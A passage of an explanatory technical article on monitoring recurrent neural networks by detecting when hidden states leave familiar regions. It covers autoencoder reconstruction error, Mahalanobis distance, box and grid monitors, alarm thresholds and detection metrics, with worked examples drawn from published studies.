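# Monitoring Recurrent Networks by Checking Whether the Hidden State Leaves Familiar Territory

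## Recurrent states and what a monitor compares them with

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time, such as words, sensor readings or video frames, and carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next. This vector, the hidden state, is the network's only memory of earlier inputs. On ordinary data, the hidden state usually stays within a small region of the values it could take. A monitor can record that region and raise an alarm when the state leaves it. The alarm may mean that the input is out-of-distribution (unlike the data or situations the network was trained on), or that the hidden state contains an error that has not yet appeared in the output.

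Recurrent networks dominated text generation until 2017, when the transformer, which processes all positions of a sequence in parallel, began to displace them (Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, *xLSTM*, 2024). *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) attributes their later revival to better training algorithms and new designs, including state-space models such as Mamba, whose state changes linearly, with coefficients that depend on the input.

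### The recurrent update and the LSTM

One equation covers the whole family:

h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_{t-1} is the state from the previous step, and f is a function with weights fixed by training. After three steps, h_3 = f(f(f(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3), so x_1 still influences h_3. *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues, 2020) treats the network as a dynamical system, a rule that moves a point through space in response to inputs. The point's path during one run is its trajectory.

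How long an input affects the state depends on f. For example, suppose the state is a single number with the update h_t = λh_{t-1} + x_t, and the input is a 1 followed by zeros. About 35% of the 1's effect remains after ten steps if λ = 0.9, and about 37% remains after a thousand steps if λ = 0.999.

Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences, because the error signal that training sends back through the steps either dies away or blows up, as the lecture notes *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026) explain. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is the classic remedy. It carries two vectors: a cell state c_t, which is the long-term store, and a hidden state h_t in the narrower sense, which is the portion of the store that reaches the rest of the network. Three gates, each a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from h_{t-1} and x_t, control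 the flow. The forget gate multiplies the old cell state, the input gate scales the new material that joins it, and the output gate sets how much of the result passes into h_t. For one memory cell, Pöppel and colleagues write:

c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t z_t,  h_t = o_t ψ(c_t)

The symbols f_t, i_t and o_t stand for the forget, input and output gates, z_t for the new material, and ψ for a squashing function, typically tanh. Suppose the old cell value is 2, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the new material is 1. The cell value becomes 2.3, but if the output gate is 0.2, h_t is only about 0.2. A monitor that records only h_t can therefore miss a large cell value when the output gate is nearly closed. The squashing function also keeps h_t between −1 and 1, while the cell state has no such limit. Good training can make an LSTM's memory last several hundred steps, according to *Deep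 Learning for Physicists* (2026).

### Why the state is worth watching

An input can affect the hidden state long after the network has read it. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks to label reviews as positive or negative, then approximated the update with a linear one near states where the network comes to rest. Each independent direction of the linear system decays like the single number above, with its own λ. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction persisted for about 1,000 steps and the next two for about 100, while the average review had about 175 words. The first words of a review could therefore still affect the state at the end, when a filter that inspects only the current word would find nothing unusual. The researchers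 were studying how such networks work and did not build a monitor.

Errors can also compound. A text generator usually trains with the correct previous word as its input, but in use it receives the previous word it generated. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, argued that one wrong word can put the state in a region that training never visited, where further wrong words become likely. They therefore replaced some of the correct words in training with the network's own. On image captioning, this raised the BLEU-4 score, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. The result is indirect evidence about states, since they measured captions and built no monitor, and substituting words at random also raised the score slightly, to 29.2. *Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score*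 (2026) starts from a similar observation, that chaining learned steps can amplify the errors of each.

A recurrent network can also shrink a disturbance to its hidden state instead of amplifying it. Ribeiro and colleagues define a contractive network as one in which any two states move closer together at every step when given the same inputs. After ten steps, a disturbance multiplied by 0.9 at each step falls to about a third of its original size, while one multiplied by 1.1 grows to 2.6 times its original size. Real networks can shrink disturbances in some parts of their state space and amplify them in others.

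### Manifolds, attractors, basins and visited regions

A manifold is a lower-dimensional surface near which the states of normal runs lie. It is like a curled sheet of paper in a three-dimensional room, where two coordinates are enough to locate any point on the sheet. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that two or three directions held about 90% of the variance of their LSTM's states over 1,000 test reviews, far fewer than the same network needed before training. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reports the same general finding for networks that sort text into categories. A monitor that tracks only these main directions might miss a departure that happens in the others.

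An attractor is a state, or a set of states such as a cycle or a chaotic set, to which the dynamics return after a small disturbance, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. In the review classifiers, the attractor was roughly a line. The state settles onto the line but can rest anywhere along it, and its position records how favourable the review has been so far. Ribeiro and colleagues' formal definition assumes a constant input. Real inputs are seldom constant, so a healthy state may spend much of its time away from any attractor.

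An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of states from which the network settles into that attractor. In a landscape with two bowls, each basin is all the ground on one side of the ridge between them. The boundary between basins is difficult to find in a large network. Eisenmann and colleagues report that earlier methods work in practice only up to about five dimensions, and their own algorithm relies on the network being piecewise linear.

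A visited region is a box, cluster or cell of state space that contains states from normal runs. It shows where the network's state has been, but not whether states outside the region are safe. More data enlarges the visited region but doesn't change the basins of attraction, which the network's weights determine.

A monitor's verdict on a state can depend on which of these structures it uses. A state can lie outside the visited region but still be in its usual basin of attraction, so it will return to the usual attractor. If normal runs use two basins, a state that crosses from one to the other at the wrong moment may land in a region that normal runs have visited, and a monitor of visited regions will not flag it.

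### The monitor in five steps

At run time nobody has the correct answer to check the network against, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, stress for vision systems, so a monitor has to work from indirect signs. The procedure is much the same everywhere:

1. Record a reference set. Run the network on data taken as normal and store its hidden states.
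2. Fit a description of the reference set. This can be the lowest and highest value of each neuron, or a second network that predicts normal behaviour.
3. Give each new state or transition a departure score, a number that grows with its distance from that description.
4. Compare the score with a threshold, set at a quantile of the scores that normal data produce.
5. Act on an alarm: log it, stop the system, reset the state, or hand control to a person or a simpler program.

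Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a network running on its own outputs has a different transition function, and possibly different attractors, from the same network running on true data. A reference set recorded in one mode may therefore describe the other badly. Resetting the hidden state to clear a fault also erases useful memory.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, describe a monitor that follows the same five steps but contains no recurrent network. They trained a world model, a network that predicts how an agent's surroundings will change, on successful demonstrations only. Given four past camera views and four commanded actions, the model turns random noise into a plausible compressed version of the next view. To score the view the camera actually recorded, they run the model backwards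 and turn that view into noise. The score is the squared distance of this noise from the centre of the noise distribution, which is typical for normal views and large for abnormal ones.

The threshold is based on the highest score from each of N further successful runs. With these peaks sorted in ascending order, the threshold is the one at position ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉, where α is the tolerable share of false alarms. For α = 0.05, that is position 19 when N = 19, which is the largest peak, and position 95 when N = 99. A 5% limit needs at least 19 runs. This method guarantees that a new successful run has at most a probability α of raising any alarm, provided that old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same source and their order carries no information.

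Using each run's peak score makes the limit apply to whole runs; with a quantile of single-step scores, alarms could accumulate over many steps. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents the peak method as simple but conservative. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) varies the threshold during a run and treats its error level as approximate because it omits the small-sample correction. Exchangeability often fails in practice. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) acknowledges this and reports that its thresholds still worked, which is encouraging for that robot but does not guarantee that they will work on another.

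### Where the state is, how it moved, where it is heading

A position score evaluates each state by itself. The crudest version checks each neuron against its own range, which misses unusual combinations of values. Suppose two neurons have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they normally rise and fall together. The states (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the centre in ordinary distance. The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlation, is about 2 for the first and 9 for the second.

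A movement score evaluates the transition from one state to the next. The monitor in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2024) uses the previous state and action to list the states that could follow, and flags an observed state that doesn't match. Huang and colleagues prefer transitions because some failures never produce a strange frame. For example, a frozen camera in their tests keeps delivering ordinary pictures while the robot moves. In a recurrent network, h_t always equals f(h_{t-1}, x_t), so recomputing f finds no error however bad the input is. The monitor therefore has to compare the transition with normal ones, or compare h_t with a prediction made before x_t arrives.

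A heading score extrapolates from the run so far. Cheng and colleagues describe a method that trains an LSTM to predict the rest of a run up to some horizon, then checks whether the predicted future satisfies a safety requirement, with a margin for prediction error. The LSTM here is part of the monitor, not the system being monitored. A heading score can trigger an alarm while the present state still looks normal, but it relies on a predictor that makes its own mistakes.

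### Measuring a monitor

The detection rate is the share of real problems that raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal steps, or of normal runs, that raise one, and the two versions can differ enormously. Huang and colleagues tested on 320 failed runs, of which 90 arose naturally and 230 were deliberate. With the camera on the robot's wrist, their main model detected 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. For 80 successful runs, those rates correspond to these counts:

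| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed run | 306 | 14 | 320 |
| Successful run | 2 | 78 | 80 |

In the table, 306 of the 308 alarms are real, but only because failures make up four-fifths of the runs. If 10 runs in 1,000 failed, the same two rates would give about 10 real alarms and 25 false ones. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) reports that one monitor on a feedforward image classifier raised alarms on 4.58% of normal inputs, and that 54.54% of those alarms coincided with a misclassification. The other alarms were for unfamiliar inputs that the network classified correctly. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) adds a separate filter for robots because an unfamiliar scene is not necessarily unsafe.

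Detection delay is the time, or number of steps, between the start of a problem and the alarm. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes an ideal detector as one with the smallest possible delay. Huang and colleagues report a mean delay of 0.98 seconds, roughly ten steps on their physical robot. This mean covers only detected failures, since a missed failure has no delay.

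AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates problems from normal cases across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen problem scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If four normal runs score 1, 2, 3 and 6 and three failed runs score 4, 5 and 8, the failed run scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. However, avoiding every false alarm in this example means flagging only scores above 6, which catches just one of the three failures.

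## A language model drifting away from its training states

A recurrent language model receives real text as input during training (teacher forcing) but its own output during generation (free running). The weights are the same in both modes, but the different inputs can make the hidden states drift away from those reached in training.

In 2015, Bengio and colleagues could only infer this drift from the quality of captions. In *Professor Forcing* (2016), Lamb, Goyal and colleagues recorded the states of networks running in both modes and plotted them with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together when it maps high-dimensional data to two dimensions. At step 500, the free-running states occupied a clearly separate region from the teacher-forced ones, though t-SNE plots can exaggerate gaps. In a network that synthesised chanting from raw audio, the average distance between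 a teacher-forced state and a free-running one was 22.8. The paper gives no average distance between two teacher-forced states, so this figure alone doesn't show how wide the gap is.

In *State-Reification Networks*, Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2019) turned the drift into a score that a monitor could use, though they did not set a threshold or build an alarm. They use "reification" to mean replacing a state with a more familiar one, and the same method can detect stray states or correct them.

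### Scoring a state with a denoising autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. A denoising autoencoder has a harder task, because it receives a corrupted copy and must return the clean original. The corruption adds a random number to each element of the vector, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If r is the function that the autoencoder computes and a⁽ⁿ⁾ is the noise added to the nth of N examples, training minimises the reconstruction loss:

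L_rec = (1/N) Σ ‖r(x⁽ⁿ⁾ + a⁽ⁿ⁾) − x⁽ⁿ⁾‖²

Here x is a hidden state recorded under teacher forcing, not an input to the language model. These recorded states are the reference set. At run time, a monitor can leave out the noise and use the reconstruction error, ‖r(x) − x‖², as its departure score.

The score rests on what the autoencoder does when it cannot tell which clean state it started from. Its best answer is an average of all the clean states that could have produced the corrupted one, with more weight on those that are common and close by. This average is shifted towards the places where states are common. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved that for an ideal autoencoder the shift has a precise meaning:

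(r(x) − x)/σ² → ∂ log p(x)/∂x  as σ → 0

The density p(x) measures how common states near x are. The right-hand side is the gradient of log p(x). It points in the direction where the density rises fastest, and it is longer where log p(x) rises more steeply.

For example, suppose the state is a single number that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With σ = 0.1, the best reconstruction of 2 is 2/1.01, or about 1.980. The shift is −0.0198, and dividing it by σ² = 0.01 gives −1.98, close to the exact gradient of −2. At 0.5 the exact gradient is only −0.5. The reconstruction error therefore grows as the state moves away from the centre, as a departure score should.

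### Where the score becomes unreliable

The proof assumes unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible autoencoder and perfect training. Even when these assumptions roughly hold, a practical autoencoder learns little about states far from the manifold, because training rarely includes them. With 1,000 units and σ = 0.1, nearly every corrupted state lies about 3.2 from its original (0.1 × √1000). Training barely constrains r much further out, so the error there could be large or small, and the shift could point away from the familiar states. For example, Alain and Bengio trained an autoencoder on points along a spiral and found that, in regions away from the spiral, it failed to learn shifts that led back.

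Lamb and colleagues point out that in practice people train with large noise as well as small, which gives the autoencoder useful examples further from the data. But large noise also blurs the autoencoder's estimate of the density. If the noise in the one-number example had σ = 1, the autoencoder would in effect model a distribution with a standard deviation of 1.41. A state at 3 is three standard deviations from the centre of the real data, but it would be only 2.1 standard deviations from the centre of the blurred distribution.

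The score can also fail close to familiar states. It measures the slope of the log-density, which is zero at a local minimum as well as at a peak. Suppose the familiar states form two groups of equal size, centred on −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1. At 0, states are 45 times rarer than at either centre, but the two groups' contributions to the slope cancel, so the reconstruction error is zero. At 4, states are 27 times as common as at 0, yet the error is clearly above zero. A monitor that uses this score would therefore rank the state at 4 as less familiar than the state at 0. Alain and Bengio observed the effect between the arms of their spiral, and *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) repeats the warning.

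*Fortified Networks* (Lamb, Binas and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same method, is inconsistent about how reliably reconstruction error signals unfamiliar data. It calls the signal reliable in its methods section and conclusion, but in its experiments section it treats reconstruction error as a heuristic that may not hold for every density. The second description fits the mathematics better.

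### The Text8 experiment

*Fortified Networks* contains the first report of the detection experiment, and *State-Reification Networks* repeats it. The researchers trained an LSTM with one layer of 1,000 units to predict the next character of Text8, a standard dataset made from Wikipedia articles. They placed a denoising autoencoder between the hidden state and the output at every step, then let the model generate text. They compared the autoencoder's reconstruction error in generation with its error under teacher forcing:

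| Characters generated | Average error, relative to teacher forcing |
|---|---|
| 50 | 103% |
| 180 | 112% |
| 300 | 134% |

The last row comes after roughly 50 words, at about six characters per word including spaces. The error rose by about 0.07 percentage points per character between the first two measurements and by 0.18 between the last two, so the drift seems to speed up. Three points are too few to show whether it continues. If the reported error is the squared distance used in training, a 34% increase means the distance grew by about 16%.

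The direction of the result fits the theory. The autoencoder learned only from teacher-forced states, and its reconstruction error on the same LSTM's states grew the longer the LSTM ran on its own output. A check on single inputs would have missed this drift, since each generated character is an ordinary letter or space.

The result is much weaker as evidence for an alarm, because all three figures are averages. The main text of the 2019 paper gives no spread, no number of sequences and no detection rate for individual sequences, and neither do the 2018 paper and its appendix. Without the spread, nobody can say how often a threshold would separate the two modes. Suppose that teacher-forced sequences have an average error of 1, that errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both modes, and that the threshold is set to give a false-alarm rate of 5% of teacher-forced sequences.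 The share of generated sequences that would raise an alarm is then:

| Standard deviation of the error | After 50 characters | After 180 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15% | 77% | nearly 100% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 15% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 8% | 17% |

Every row of this table is compatible with the published averages. In the middle row, a 3% rise in the mean lifts the alarm rate only from 5% to 7%, so we could infer almost nothing about a sequence from an alarm after 50 characters. Averaging the score over many steps could reduce the spread, but consecutive hidden states share most of their memory, so their errors are likely to rise and fall together and averaging would help less than it does with independent measurements.

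The experiment also doesn't show whether a high error means bad text, because Lamb and colleagues did not rate the generated passages or compare their quality with the error. A passage on a rare subject could have a high error and still read well, while a model stuck repeating a common phrase might have a low one. They also did not feed the LSTM real text of an unfamiliar kind, so the experiment doesn't show whether the error would detect unfamiliar input as well as it detects a long run. Drift on inputs longer than those in training is a related problem, and it is more acute in state-space language models.

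Another experiment in the paper supports monitoring hidden states rather than raw inputs, although it used small image classifiers with no recurrence. The researchers divided an autoencoder's reconstruction error on adversarial images, which carry small changes designed to cause a wrong answer, by its error on clean images. As they made the autoencoder smaller, this ratio stayed roughly constant for autoencoders on a hidden layer but fell rapidly for those on the image itself. A small autoencoder can therefore be enough to monitor hidden states, which matters because the monitor has to run at every step.

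Conference slides for *State Reification Networks*, by Lamb, Binas and colleagues, list three open problems: whether the method scales to harder tasks and larger datasets, whether squared error is the right loss, and whether the changes that make hidden states easier to reify are good ones. Generative models have improved greatly since 2019. Huang and colleagues' surgical-robot monitor uses a newer generative model to apply the same broad idea, though it scores camera views rather than recurrent hidden states.

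### Pulling the state back

The second use of state reification is to clean the hidden state before the network carries it to the next step. For this, Lamb and colleagues used an attractor network, a method from Mozer, Kazakov and Lindsey (2018), in *State-Denoised Recurrent Neural Networks*. The attractor network is a small recurrent network inside the main one. After each input, the main network waits while the attractor network runs several steps of its own:

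a_k = f(W a_{k−1} + c)

The vector c is a projection of the hidden state and stays fixed. The vector a starts at zero and changes until it settles, and a final layer turns the settled value into a cleaned hidden state. If the weights W are symmetric, no unit inhibits itself, and f is a function such as tanh, then a always approaches either a single point or a cycle of two points. When tested by itself, the attractor network usually settled in under five steps.

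Training alternates between two steps. The researchers first adjust all the weights slightly to improve performance on the main task. They then recompute the hidden states for the training sequences, add noise to them, and adjust the attractor network so that it recovers the clean versions. The clean states change as the main network learns, so the attractor network has to keep adapting to them.

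The parity task shows why this might help. The network reads ten binary digits and must answer 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. A perfect solution needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", but a recurrent network's values are continuous and can drift between them. Mozer and colleagues trained on 256 of the 1,024 possible sequences, then tested on the other 768 and on the training sequences with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each digit. They ran the experiment 100 times with three designs: a plain network, a network with the attractor hardware but no denoising goal, and the full method. The full method was significantly more accurate than both others on both tests. Since the second design had the same hardware, the extra units cannot explain the gain.

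The researchers also measured how scattered the states were. They divided each unit's range into eight intervals and computed the entropy of the states' distribution across the cells this created. Entropy is lower when the network uses fewer cells or uses them less evenly. It was 4.03 for the plain network and 3.70 for the full method, with standard errors of about 0.05. Two equally common states would have an entropy of 1 bit, so the network moved towards the ideal solution but remained far from it. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) describes a stricter design, in which the network moves between a finite set of learned states.

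Pulling states together can hurt performance when the task requires distinct states. In the majority task, the network must determine whether a sequence contains more 1s than 0s, so it has to keep count, which takes about 70 distinct states for 35 digits. The full method neither helped nor hurt on long new sequences. Mozer and colleagues also varied the noise used to train the attractor network on the parity task. The attractor network barely changed the state when trained with too little noise, and merged states that should have stayed separate when trained with too much.

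Correction can also prevent the monitor from detecting a departure. Suppose a parity network represents "even" as −1 and "odd" as +1, and a disturbance moves the state from +1 to −0.2. The state is now in the basin of attraction of −1, the nearer of the two, so the attractor network pulls it there. The corrected state looks normal but represents the wrong parity, and the final answer will be wrong unless a second error cancels the first. A monitor that reads the state after correction gives it a score of 0, while one that reads it before correction measures a distance of 0.8 from the nearest familiar state and can raise an alarm.

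A system that corrects its states should therefore record each state before the correction. With a denoising autoencoder, this takes almost no extra computation, because the size of the correction, ‖r(x) − x‖, is the square root of the departure score. A run of small corrections in the same direction could also reveal a persistent fault that no single score would. Lamb and colleagues tested detection and correction on different tasks and with different mechanisms. They do not report whether correcting the states of the Text8 model improved its text.

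### A classifier that compares the two modes

The 2016 paper addressed the same problem with a different method, professor forcing, which adds a second network called a discriminator. The discriminator reads a whole trajectory of hidden states and estimates the probability D that it came from teacher forcing. The generator trains on its usual task and also learns to make its free-running trajectories resemble teacher-forced ones. Its penalty for a free-running trajectory is −log D, which falls from 2.3 at D = 0.1 to 0.7 at D = 0.5. The researchers used the discriminator for training, not as an alarm. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) still cites the method.

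A discriminator can learn to detect familiar states in an unfamiliar order, which a denoising autoencoder would miss because it scores one state at a time. However, the discriminator needs examples of both modes, and it may not detect a kind of departure that was absent from its training. The 2016 version also reads each trajectory forwards and backwards, so it cannot classify a segment until the segment ends. In a handwriting experiment the segments were 50 steps long, which would mean a detection delay of up to about 50 steps.

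The paper reports no detection rate for the discriminator, but it describes a rule that stopped the discriminator's training whenever its accuracy passed 99% (chance was 50%), because further training hurt the generator. The rule suggests that the two modes were at times almost perfectly separable, at least on the training data. That would be a much clearer separation than a 3% difference in means, but the comparison is loose because the networks and tasks differ and the discriminator used whole trajectories.

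*Professor Forcing* also offers some evidence that drift in the states goes with worse output. In the chanting network, the method cut the average distance between the two modes from 22.8 to 16.4, and the average rating from 29 listeners rose from 1.30 to 2.20 on a scale of 1 to 3. In the handwriting experiment, volunteers preferred the new method's samples in 77% of 768 comparisons. The benefit was small or absent elsewhere. On character-level text, the prediction error fell only from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character. The researchers found no difference on word-level text, or in speech synthesis with training sequences shorter than 100 steps. These results compare whole networks, so they do not show that the samples with the most unusual states were the worst.

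Professor forcing trains the generator to make the discriminator fail. If the same discriminator then monitored the network, a low alarm rate could mean either that the states had stopped drifting or that the generator had learned to drift in ways the discriminator misses. A monitor for such a network would need a score that was not used in its training.

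## Boxes, clusters and state machines built from visited states

A monitor can recognise familiar states without training a second network, by recording the region that normal runs visited. The simplest record is each neuron's lowest and highest values in the reference set. These ranges form a box, and a state is outside it if any neuron is out of range. For 64 neurons, the monitor stores only 128 numbers, however large the reference set is. Such ranges can reveal a fault that shows up in a single memory cell, as the next section describes for a navigation agent. But a single box around all normal states usually encloses large areas that no normal run has visited.

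### Boxes around clusters

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, reduced this empty space by using many small boxes. They monitored feedforward image classifiers, which have no hidden state, so they watched the layers close to the output. They ran the training images through the network, kept the layer values for those it classified correctly, and grouped the values by class. They then split each class into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every point to the nearest of k centres and adjusts the centres until they stop moving. Finally, they drew one box around each cluster.

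At run time, the network predicts a class, and the monitor accepts the prediction only if the layer values lie inside one of that class's boxes. To test this, the researchers trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and used the rest as novel inputs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the monitor checked 10,000 images in about two seconds. With five known and five unknown digits, enlarging every box by 9% removed all false alarms on the test images, though larger boxes can also cause the monitor to accept more unknown digits.

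The number of false alarms depends on how many states went into each box. If a box is built from n normal states and a new normal state comes from the same source, the new state's value for any one neuron is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values, so it falls outside the old range with probability 2/(n + 1). If 64 neurons vary independently, a box built from 10,000 states excludes about 1.3% of new normal states. If we split the same states into 25 clusters of 400, each box excludes about 27%. Correlation between neurons lowers both figures, but boxes built from fewer states still tend to raise more false alarms. On a traffic-sign dataset with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, Henzinger and colleagues had to use coarser clusters and enlarge the boxes by 10%.

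They also show that once no further normal input would enlarge the boxes, every alarm is genuine. This is almost true by definition, and a finite reference set is not enough to confirm that the boxes have reached that point.

The original method gives only a yes or no, so it treats a state just outside a box the same as one far away. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, instead count how many ranges the new values exceed. They do this for each box of the predicted class and use the lowest count as the departure score.

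### Distance that accounts for correlation

A box ignores correlation between neurons. Take again two units with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and a box that runs from −2 to 2 for each. The states (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both well inside it, but the squared Mahalanobis distance separates them:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the new state, μ is the mean of the reference set, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of units varies together. For two units with standardized values a and b and correlation ρ, the formula becomes (a² − 2ρab + b²)/(1 − ρ²). With ρ = 0.9, the state (1, 1) scores 0.2/0.19, or about 1.05, and (1, −1) scores 3.8/0.19 = 20. If normal states follow a Gaussian distribution, 99% of them score below 9.21 and only about one in 22,000 scores 20 or higher. A monitor with a threshold of 9.21 accepts (1, 1) and flags (1, −1).

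*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied this distance to the hidden layers of classifiers, with a separate mean for each class. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that a single distribution without class labels performed as well. A single distribution is convenient for recurrent networks because their states in the middle of a sequence may not belong to any class yet.

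When the distance is measured from a single mean, it is zero midway between two equal groups of familiar states, a weakness that reconstruction error shares. The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate, because 1,000 units require 500,500 separate numbers. *Igeood* (2022) notes that the estimated matrix is often not full rank, which means that the reference states do not vary in some directions and the matrix has no inverse. The usual substitute, the pseudo-inverse, gives those directions zero weight, so a state could move along one of them without raising its score, even though this would be a clear departure from normal runs. Adding a small constant to every variance avoids this.

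Szyc and Walkowiak (2021), in *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis*, found that a method based on local density often did better in layers with many dimensions. The method compares how crowded the space is around a new point with how crowded it is around that point's neighbours, and assumes no overall shape for the data.

Clustering can compensate for ignoring correlation, as Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, showed on feedforward image classifiers. One of their monitors gives each neuron a range that holds about 95% of its normal values, then raises an alarm if too few neurons are within range. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance. They set each threshold so that the monitor stayed silent on 90% of correctly classified images, then measured the share of misclassified images that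 raised an alarm. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the results were:

| Monitor | No clusters | Three clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Range for each neuron | 5.2% | 21.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 24.2% | 16.2% |

An alarm that went off at random on 10% of images would catch about 10% of the mistakes, so the plain ranges did worse than chance. Clusters helped the ranges because a set of small boxes can fit a diagonal cloud of points. The Mahalanobis distance already accounts for correlation, and splitting the data probably hurt it by leaving fewer points for each covariance estimate. The best monitor in the table missed three-quarters of the mistakes.

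### From visited cells to transitions

A monitor for a recurrent network can also check the order in which the hidden state visits regions. Suppose normal runs always move from region A to B and then to C. If an unusual input moves the state straight from A to C, both regions are familiar, but the transition is new.

In *Deep Cruiser*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test speech recognition software, not to raise alarms at run time. They divided the hidden-state space into a grid of equal cells and recorded which cells the training recordings visited. They then altered test recordings in ways that should not affect the words a listener hears, such as small changes in volume or speed. Altered recordings that reached new cells became starting points for further tests. They also defined transition coverage, the share of transitions seen in training that also occur in a set of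 tests, but evaluated only the coverage of single cells.

Their network was an LSTM with a state of 2,048 numbers. Ten intervals per number would give 10²⁰⁴⁸ cells, while a fifth of the training data produced only about 44 million states. They therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and kept just three. They compared four grids:

| Intervals per direction | Cells in the grid | Cells visited in training | Share of visited cells reached by 100 test recordings |
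|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 553 | 26.1% |
| 20 | 8,000 | 3,291 | 20.1% |
| 50 | 125,000 | 40,589 | 12.3% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 263,106 | 5.5% |

States seen in training covered 55% of the cells in the coarsest grid, so a state moved to a random cell would go unnoticed more than half the time. In the finest grid, they covered only 26%, but ordinary variation then moves the state into different cells. Du and colleagues compared 10,000 altered recordings with their originals, measuring overlap as the number of cells both visited divided by the number either visited. The overlap was at most 0.1 for more than 85% of the recordings with 100 intervals, and at least 0.3 for more than 90% of them with ten.

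Low overlap does not necessarily cause a false alarm, because other training recordings may have visited the new cells. The researchers do not report how often normal recordings entered cells that training never reached. They found that altered recordings with more transcription errors tended to overlap less with their originals. A monitor at run time has no original to compare with, so it could not use this measure directly.

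Tracking transitions between cells makes the shortage of data worse. The 553 cells of the coarsest grid allow about 306,000 ordered pairs, and the 263,106 cells of the finest allow about 69 billion. Even if each of the 44 million recorded steps were a different transition, they would cover less than 0.1% of the finest grid's pairs. Most of those pairs may be impossible, but the recorded steps can't be used to distinguish an impossible transition from a rare one that is missing from the data.

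The model in *Deep Cruiser* also gives each transition a probability, which depends on the present cell and the input. In 2019, Du, Xie and colleagues left out the input in *DeepStellar*, which made the model a Markov chain, where the probability of the next cell depends only on the present one. If a quarter of the training steps that leave one cell lead to another, that transition has a probability of 0.25. They also measured how similar two runs are by the cells and transitions the runs share. For the spoken sentences "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature", the similarity was 0.71 for cells and 0.64 for transitions.

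They used these similarities to detect adversarial inputs, and report catching 89% of them in speech recognition and 97% in image classification. The abstract describes the 97% as accuracy, which would also count false alarms, so it is unclear what the figure measures.

### What projection discards

Projecting the state onto a few directions makes a grid possible, but it can remove the departure the monitor is meant to detect. In the example with two correlated units, the main direction is the line where both units are equal, and it holds 95% of the variance. The normal state (1, 1) lies 1.41 from the centre along this line, while the abnormal state (1, −1) projects to the centre. A monitor that keeps only this direction would therefore rate the abnormal state as more typical.

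The same thing can happen in a real network, such as Maheswaranathan and colleagues' review classifiers, because variance measures how much normal states differ from each other, not where a fault will appear. A monitor can detect such faults by also scoring the distance between the full state and its projection. In the example, that distance is 0 for (1, 1) and 1.41 for (1, −1), compared with a usual size of about 0.3.

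### Predicting errors from a state machine

*DeepCover* (Golshanrad and Faghih, 2024) replaced the grid with clusters and used the result to predict mistakes in recurrent networks. The researchers trained three kinds of network, each with a recurrent layer of 64 units: a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, and a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. Some networks classified MNIST digits, each read as a sequence of 28 rows, and others classified one-second recordings of eight spoken commands such as "stop" and "left". The plain network performed poorly on speech, so the researchers excluded it from those experiments. The other five networks, three for digits and two for speech, were more than 95% accurate.

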